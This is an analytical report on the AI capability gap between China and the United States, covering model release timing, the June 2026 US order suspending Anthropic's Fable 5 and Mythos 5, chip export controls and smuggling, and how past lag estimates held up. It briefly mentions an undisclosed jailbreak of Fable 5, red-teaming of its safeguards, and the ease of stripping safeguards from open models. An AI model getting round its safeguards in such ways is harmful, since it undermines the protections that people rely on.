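The estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones all compare models that customers or government testers could use. Companies normally decide when to give them access, but in June 2026 the American government overruled one company. Moonshot's unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro is one of the few unreleased Chinese models that outsiders know anything about.

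### How release dates distort the lag

A company can use a model in-house for weeks or months before anyone else sees it. If one country's companies wait longer than the other's, release dates give a misleading lag:

lag between releases = lag between completion dates + Chinese company's delay − American company's delay

When both companies wait equally long, the delays cancel out. When the American company waits longer, China looks closer than it is.

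This can be tried on Claude Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro, since UK AISI's December test found them about equally good at hacking. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The completion dates in the table are invented, but Anthropic certainly took more than a few days to release Mythos 5 after finishing it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it, the American government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in the weeks before release attacking the safeguards of Fable 5, which launched alongside Mythos 5.

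| Dates used | Claude Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual release | 9 June | 23 October | 136 days |
| Invented completion dates, Moonshot releasing after two weeks | 28 April | 9 October | 164 days |
| Invented completion dates, Moonshot releasing after ten weeks | 28 April | 14 August | 108 days |

The 56-day spread is almost as large as the two-month difference between CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro (eight months) and GLM-5.2 (six months).

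Measuring how far Chinese models lag is even harder when a company never puts a model on general sale. In their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee compared Z.ai's newest open-weight model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An American developer had reported in September that the Chinese model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier". The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity.

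Five months isn't much less than six, so their conclusion depends mostly on the word "safely". They point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The five months are also open to argument. The Chinese model was almost certainly GLM-5.3, for which Z.ai had its own results in August, four months after Mythos Preview. Raschka's method counts only publicly available closed models, so it would never measure a gap from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's own estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months.

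### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone but restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations it calls Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government forced the company to take both models offline three days after the launch.

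The order, an export control directive, required Anthropic to block access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure it complied.

The government's letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and wrote that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

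According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5's launch but only 15 days after its return. If the order had lasted three weeks longer, K3 would have launched while Anthropic's best model on general sale was Opus 4.8, which K3 beat in several rankings. China would then have looked closer to the United States without any change in either country's engineering work.

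### What each side may be holding back

Some restricted American models are fairly well understood because the public has government test results for them, from CAISI for Mythos Preview and from UK AISI for Mythos 5. David Sacks said in July that counting models still in development would make the American lead larger, but nobody outside the companies could check this.

Even less is known about China's unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that China operates models the public can't use, so "we have limited visibility into their true capabilities". Perez thought the real gap between American and Chinese models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest, but he didn't name any unreleased model that was better than the released ones.

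Chinese companies have good reason to release models quickly, because many of them win users by giving their models away. But they use models in-house first, as Moonshot says it did with an early version of K3.

Chinese laboratories may not keep releasing their models quickly. The House chairmen wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. On 10 November a bulletin from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed proposed Chinese rules on exporting frontier AI models among its highlights. If Beijing adopts such rules, foreign testers could lose access to China's best models, and the published lag would then grow even if Chinese laboratories kept pace.

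### What the official assessments measure

In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, quoted by The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies wrote that China "is the most capable competitor in this field" and wants to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Neither claim measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, since both would be true whether the gap were three weeks or a year. Intelligence agencies normally keep the evidence for such judgements classified, so outsiders can't tell whether this one rests on secret information about Chinese models or on public benchmarks.

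The House China committee was more concerned with how China gets its technology. It published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* on 16 April, according to *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026). A November news item, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026), wrongly presented the investigation as new. The committee wrote that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications". The stack is everything from the machines that make chips to the applications people use. The committee's evidence for this aim includes a speech Xi Jinping gave to the Politburo in April 2025. The speech is good evidence of what Xi wants, but it doesn't show how good Chinese models are.

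The two House committees had more direct evidence about models for their joint report in November. They received classified briefings, as well as documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, including records of the companies' own evaluations. The company records should show whether Chinese models are good enough for particular jobs at a particular price, which is a different question from how close they are to the frontier.

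The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, concentrated on chips and the military. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI "from wafer to weights". The commission found that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail those from Nvidia and AMD, and that China is also behind in memory, chipmaking tools and software. "The resulting gap in compute is substantial," it wrote, as quoted in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). The commission attributed most of that gap to American export controls.

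The commission also wrote that China was trying to evade those controls to get chips for its "intelligentization drive", the Chinese military's term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. 吳's account of the report, *算力缺口「相當大」！* ("The computing gap is 'considerable'!", 2026), describes procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which units linked to the military sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulations and AI development. These requests don't prove that the chips were delivered, though 吳 also reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, recently obtained H200s.

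This is decent evidence that China's military prefers Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones. It doesn't show what the military has built with them.

The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February, according to The Cipher Brief. The Pentagon lists companies for their ties to China's armed forces, so a company with mediocre models could be on the list.

### How far behind China is in chips

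The gap in chips is far larger than the gap in models, but its size depends on whether one compares individual chips, yearly production or all the chips companies can use.

In testimony in June, David Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. American production would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

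The gap in the computing power available to companies is much smaller. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about six or seven times as much computing power installed as Chinese firms can use, assuming that Washington doesn't tighten its controls much further. Most of the difference between a factor of 43 and a factor of seven probably comes from foreign chips, which Chinese companies buy with a licence, smuggle or rent abroad.

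Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 provide roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that relays this estimate, also cites Institute for Progress research estimating that rented computing makes up a quarter of China's total. The two groups may have used different totals, so adding the shares is risky, but they suggest that China gets something like half of its AI computing power from smuggled chips and rented computing.

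That supports Jake Sullivan's explanation of how Chinese models stay so close. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations in July that China was becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its position. He noted that the White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If the accusation is right, K3 is much better evidence of what Chinese engineers can do with Nvidia's hardware than of what they could do with Huawei's.

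Rhodium Group estimated that if Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American computing power through large American cloud providers, the gap would fall from seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030. If Washington instead stops the smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws export licences, the gap would double from six to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending on how quickly China expands its own production. Today's gap in chips is therefore a poor guide to the gap in 2030.

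### Diverted and licensed chips

Evidence that chips were being diverted to China drew much more attention in late 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, received at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia hardware, and the Justice Department is investigating whether the chips reached China. In November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

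On 1 December Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave House investigators an 11-hour closed interview. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) contrasts this with Huang's written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Both statements could be true, because customers other than Megaspeed may have diverted chips.

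Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it. Huang faced more questions about smuggling and Megaspeed at a Senate hearing two days later (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

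Huang's acknowledgement confirms that chips were diverted, but not how many. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* says that China has obtained $10 billion of restricted chips. The commentary also describes the Megaspeed investigation as unfinished, so the figure is less certain than it sounds. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is also uncertain, because it is an estimate of an activity that everyone involved tries to hide.

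Licences are easier to count, but not all licensed chips are delivered. American regulators approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. When The Cipher Brief wrote about the approvals after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Nvidia hadn't delivered any H200s, because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese chips. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in China in its third quarter. Even at only $20,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips. Stan reported that Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Huang's brief absence, said in November that the shipments had stopped.

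Chip exports to China also affect the American side of the comparison. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in May that chip manufacturing was limiting how fast American companies could build data centres. An older H200 uses some of the same factory capacity as a newer chip. According to CNAS (2026), each chip sold to China therefore means one fewer for an American company.

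### Whether the fastest adopter wins

Some analysts think a few months' lead in models matters little. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever puts them to work fastest and has the best operational data. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so by this argument a country three months behind in models could still be ahead on the battlefield.

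Chinese policy fits this view. In April Kyle Chan of Brookings told the House China committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in all areas. Chan (2026) said they aim to put AI to use. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* makes the same point about Chinese companies, which give their models away partly to spread them at home and abroad. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says China chose to compete on deployment partly because of its own constraints.

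*Two Loops* (2026), by the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how this could become a lasting advantage. Factories that use AI generate data about industrial work, which companies can use to build better industrial AI. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so the cycle depends less and less on the newest chips. The paper warns that controls on the chips used for training might succeed and still not prevent China from gaining this advantage.

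A recent crime also supports the "good enough" argument. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins succeeded even though CAISI had found DeepSeek's models well behind American ones at hacking.

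The evidence that China is ahead in adoption is weaker. Stanford University's AI Index ranked the United States 24th, with 28% of people using AI, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. Those figures show that the United States is slow to adopt AI, but none of them is for China. They also measure civilian use, and few people would call Singapore a stronger AI power than the United States because of its higher figure.

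Cost and energy also complicate the comparison. Anyone can download K3 for free, but McGuire pointed out that Moonshot's own service charges more for it than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models. PolitiFact found that China is strong in electricity generation, which will help it run data centres once it has the chips for them. The United States has the chips, but local opposition to data centres is growing there.

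A country's military can't necessarily use the country's best AI model. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. If an American lead depends on Anthropic's model, Claude, the American military may not share that lead.

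Many military systems also have to work without an internet connection. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. An open-weight model can run offline, but one as large as K3 wouldn't fit in a drone. Some documented Chinese military uses are much more ordinary. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, for example, found DeepSeek's models in the military's healthcare system.

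One reply to the adoption argument is that using AI takes chips too, so a country short of computing power can't run its best models for every factory and military unit. The commission's staff are right that smaller open models reduce this problem, but those models are least useful for the long, difficult tasks on which Chinese models already do worst.

The other reply is that if a model could design its successor without human help, the first company to have one might quickly extend its lead, and an advantage of a few months could become decisive. Rhodium Group says full self-improvement of this kind is not yet possible but may be close. Anthropic and many China hawks take the prospect seriously and want tighter chip controls now. Huang plays it down and argues that tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. The two sides could want opposite policies even if they agreed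 that China is six months behind.

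## What the speakers stand to gain, and how past claims held up

Some speakers change their estimate of the gap but keep the same policy. In January 2025 David Sacks put China three to six months behind. He took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump "was right to rescind" Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On 8 June 2026 he put America's lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could end it, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). After Kimi K3 came out in July, he said Chinese models were at or near the frontier and blamed regulation. Six days later he wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that Trump's "light-touch regulatory approach is working", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI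 surge* (2026).

So both bad and good news were used to argue for lighter rules in America, as evidence either that such rules were needed or that they were working. This casts more doubt on the argument than on the estimates, because someone who would ask for the same policy whether the estimate was three months or nine has little to gain by distorting it.

### What each speaker asked for

Sacks also wanted looser rules on chip exports. In the June 2025 speech that made his "three to six months" estimate famous, he played down smuggling, saying that servers are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors". PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reports both remarks. The estimate was reasonable for R1. But if Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, the remark about smuggling was badly wrong. Transformer lists Sacks as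 an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which could gain from lighter regulation. When supporters of a harder line on China criticised his approach in October 2025, he told Bloomberg, "I consider myself to be a China hawk" (*Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*, 2025).

Nvidia's Jensen Huang praises Chinese models more warmly than any other American executive. In July 2026 he called them "excellent" and said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. Every company that runs an open-weight model needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of the best ones. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become its main customers. Nvidia also wants to sell chips to China and has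 called export controls "misguided".

OpenAI described a narrow and shrinking American lead in its March 2025 proposals to the White House, which mention China more than 30 times. According to Transformer, the company cited China to support every policy it wanted, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for government help against distillation.

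Anthropic's main requests are tighter chip controls and action on distillation, both of which would hurt its competitors. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months, said the company had "a pretty good handle" on it, and blamed distillation for the lead not being longer, Seth reported. But Anthropic has also asked for rules that would cost it money. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios.

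A ban on Chinese models would remove cheap competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, yet neither has publicly supported one. OpenAI signed an open letter defending open-weight models, along with Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic didn't sign, but Dario Amodei wrote on 27 July that he opposed a ban, though he disputed the letter's claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. Forlini thinks OpenAI may have feared giving the government more say over which models companies can sell. The companies' private positions may differ. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The source didn't name the companies.

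The Commerce Department measures Chinese models through CAISI, promotes American AI and enforces the chip rules. When CAISI published K3's hacking results in July 2026, another Commerce bureau was investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips. In 2025, the year CAISI published its critical evaluation of DeepSeek, the department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. Axios reported that officials killed both plans because they worried about stifling innovation. Nothing suggests that the department's other work changed CAISI's scores, but it is a good reason to read the scores instead of Lutnick's description of them.

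Chinese developers want to attract customers and, increasingly, shareholders. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026). The July valuation was about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Z.ai also planned to sell more shares in Shanghai, so it had much to gain from a claim that GLM-5.2 nearly matches Claude.

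### How a small gap supports opposite policies

Anthropic argues that America should restrict chips more tightly because China is close. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* also recommends this, because Moonshot "almost certainly" trained K3 on American chips. But Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports that analysts took K3 as a sign of the limits of chip controls. If Chinese companies can get this close despite the controls, opponents of the controls can argue that America is giving up sales for very little. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

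A large gap can also support either policy. Supporters of controls can say the controls are working, and opponents can say America is far enough ahead to sell chips safely. The size of the gap can't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about how good Chinese models would be under different rules. Rhodium Group's projections of computing power with and without tighter controls are more useful for that question than any estimate of the gap in months.

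People also used K3 to argue about subjects other than chips. The day after its release, Sacks used it to warn about regulation, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, asked why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when China spent so much less. All three could accept that K3 was good and still disagree about what had gone wrong.

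A lead of a few months is convenient for almost anyone lobbying in Washington, because it is small enough to cause alarm but still worth protecting. This may be one reason people keep citing "three to six months" and "six to nine months", though both estimates are also close to what testers have measured.

One proposal would have given companies a more direct reason to talk up Chinese models. In July 2026 the government was reportedly considering faster approval for American models that were no more capable than the best Chinese open-source ones. Transformer considered this sensible, but it would mean an American company could release its own model sooner by persuading officials that K3 was very good.

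### The public split among Trump's advisers

K3 came out on a Thursday, and by the weekend several current and former Trump advisers were arguing about it on X. Sacks called Anthropic's models "woke" and "lobotomized". On Sunday 19 July he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputed Sacks's criticisms. He also attacked the White House's new process for reviewing models before release, calling it a "de facto licensing regime", and predicted that the administration might quietly make American companies afraid to use Kimi. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that any decision would go through "the democratic process" and called Ball a "supreme village idiot", according to The Algorithm, *MIT Technology Review*'s AI newsletter. Sriram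 Krishnan, who had recently left the White House, was milder, praising a post by the investor Bill Gurley that ended "We need to let the free market work" (Nusca, 2026, *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?*).

Sacks and Ball argued about what to do, and very little about how good K3 was. Ball's new employer stood to lose customers to K3, but he opposed the government's review process and didn't ask for protection. Both men disliked federal approval of models, but they took opposite sides because Sacks blamed the big American AI companies for wanting it.

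The administration then tried to satisfy both camps. Michael Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation" in open development while accusing Moonshot of theft, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that cutting off foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence". Officials had discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, but after protests from Silicon Valley they focused instead on making American models more competitive, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by The Decoder. The AI framework that followed did not cover open models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What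 Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Why admissions carry more weight

A statement is good evidence when the speaker would be much less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that K3 trails Claude Fable 5. Moonshot might say that K3 trails 30% of the time if it's true, but perhaps only 1% of the time if it's false. The statement is then 30 times more likely if it's true, so hearing it should make the reader about 97% confident that K3 trails.

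Now suppose a commerce secretary would be 90% likely to say that American AI dominates if the lead were large, and 60% likely to say so if it were small. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the lead was large should raise that only to 60% after hearing the statement. These numbers are invented, but they show why Moonshot's one sentence about trailing is stronger evidence than many speeches claiming an American lead.

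Moonshot's admission held up. Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and by The Decoder's count, K3 came first in only about seven of the 35 tests in Moonshot's own table. But the admission hurt Moonshot less than it might seem. Independent testers would publish scores within days, so a false claim to be the best would not have lasted. Being third behind two named American models is also good advertising. And a Chinese company has some reason to avoid looking too strong, since Washington was openly discussing sanctions within a week. The rule also covers only what Moonshot conceded. In the same post, Moonshot said K3 consistently beat older models, an ordinary sales claim that its own table didn't fully support.

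CAISI's praise for Chinese models is harder to weigh, because some of it did not conflict with the Commerce Department's interests. Calling Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model only ranks it against other Chinese models. Finding "growing depth" in China's AI industry may even help CAISI justify its existence as a testing centre. The praise for GLM-5.2's security did not conflict with the department's interests either. NIST (2026) wrote that the model "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that anyone running such a model can get around its safeguards.

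Two other findings deserve extra trust because they were more awkward for the department. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model from any country, which put China ahead in a category where Washington wants American companies to lead. It also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which gives businesses a reason to buy Chinese models. The first finding has outside support, at least in hacking, where UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 to be the strongest open-weight model at the time.

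### Interested speakers can be right

Nearly everyone who knows much about these models has a financial, career or policy interest in how good people think they are. Ignoring all of these speakers would leave very little evidence. Their interests are a good reason to check their claims, but having an interest doesn't prove the claims false.

In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. Seven years later OpenAI had much the same reasons to make officials worry about its rivals, but it correctly told them it was four to six months ahead.

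Critics of the companies have interests too. Transformer, in its article on how the industry uses the race with China, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises Anthropic along with the other companies, so the funding is not a good reason to dismiss it.

### How the claims held up

The table compares the main claims with later evidence. A claim can be scored only if it is clear which models it covers and what counts as being ahead.

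| Date | Speaker | Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | Four to six months ahead of rivals | DeepSeek caught up in about five months | Right on timing, wrong on who would catch up |
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek V3 close to American models 7–10 months older | 9.8 months behind on the Intelligence Index | Right |
| June 2025 | Sacks | China "maybe" three to six months behind | R1 came four months after o1-preview, but Epoch AI's average lag was seven months | Right for R1, probably too short in general |
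| September 2025 | Lutnick | "American AI dominates" | America led on most tests, with a near-tie in general knowledge | Too vague to score |
| November 2025 | Huang | China "nanoseconds behind" | No measurement could confirm it | Too vague to score |
| January 2026 | Trump | America leads "by a lot" | America did lead, by several months on most counts | Right on who leads, too vague on how far |
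| April 2026 | Bessent | America three to six months ahead | CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind | Too short by CAISI's measure |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro about eight months behind | GLM-5.2, with similar scores, came out about six months behind in July | Reasonable for V4 Pro, but less exact than it sounds |
| June 2026 | Sacks | Lead of six to nine months | CAISI's July result was about six | Right, at the low end |
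| July 2026 | Chhabra | Average lead of six to nine months | CAISI found six to eight for spring and early summer models, but K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's count | Right until K3 |
| July 2026 | Axios | America's lead "is gone" | K3 trailed on general indexes and was far behind in hacking | Wrong |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk | Gap nearly "a matter of weeks" | About five weeks on early rankings, three months on a broader index | Too short on the broader index |
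| July 2026 | Rob Lee, SANS Institute | A Chinese open-weight model "on par with Mythos" by the end of the year | Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks | Right for network attacks |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance gap of about 3% | True on LiveBench, but far larger on Artificial Analysis's index | True of one test |

The estimates from American companies held up well, although all of them came from people with something to gain. Amodei also showed how he had compared the models, so readers could check his reasoning without having to trust him. The worst claim in the table came from Axios, a news outlet with no policy to promote, which said in its headline and opening sentence that the American lead had ended. Elsewhere in the same article, Axios wrote more carefully that K3 had caught up with models that had "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago", which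 is defensible given Arena's rankings.

CAISI's two results conflict only if "eight months" was meant as a permanent description of China's lag. They concern different models and partly different tests, and the two-month difference is probably within the method's uncertainty. A range of six to ten months would have been a better figure for readers to remember in May.

Lee's forecast, which Duncan quotes in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, was the boldest in the table and was almost fully right. Lee works for a company that sells cybersecurity training, so an alarming forecast was good for its business. The British simulations didn't test how well K3.1 Pro builds browser exploits, so we can't say that it equals Mythos in everything.

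The table omits two well-known claims because nobody outside the companies can test them. Chhabra said America could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation, and Sacks said unreleased models make the American lead larger.

Few published sources have rated the accuracy of such claims. PolitiFact rated Trump's "by a lot" claim Half True. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others about how technology companies have used the race with China. The paper traces the policies the companies wanted, which helps in judging their motives but doesn't show whose estimates were accurate.

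It is too early to judge some forecasts. In July Transformer expected Chinese companies to stop releasing the weights of their best models "rather soon", but Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. Also in November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. On 3 December the best of them was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. Nobody can fairly score Ahmed's forecast until Chinese companies release models trained mostly under the new restrictions.
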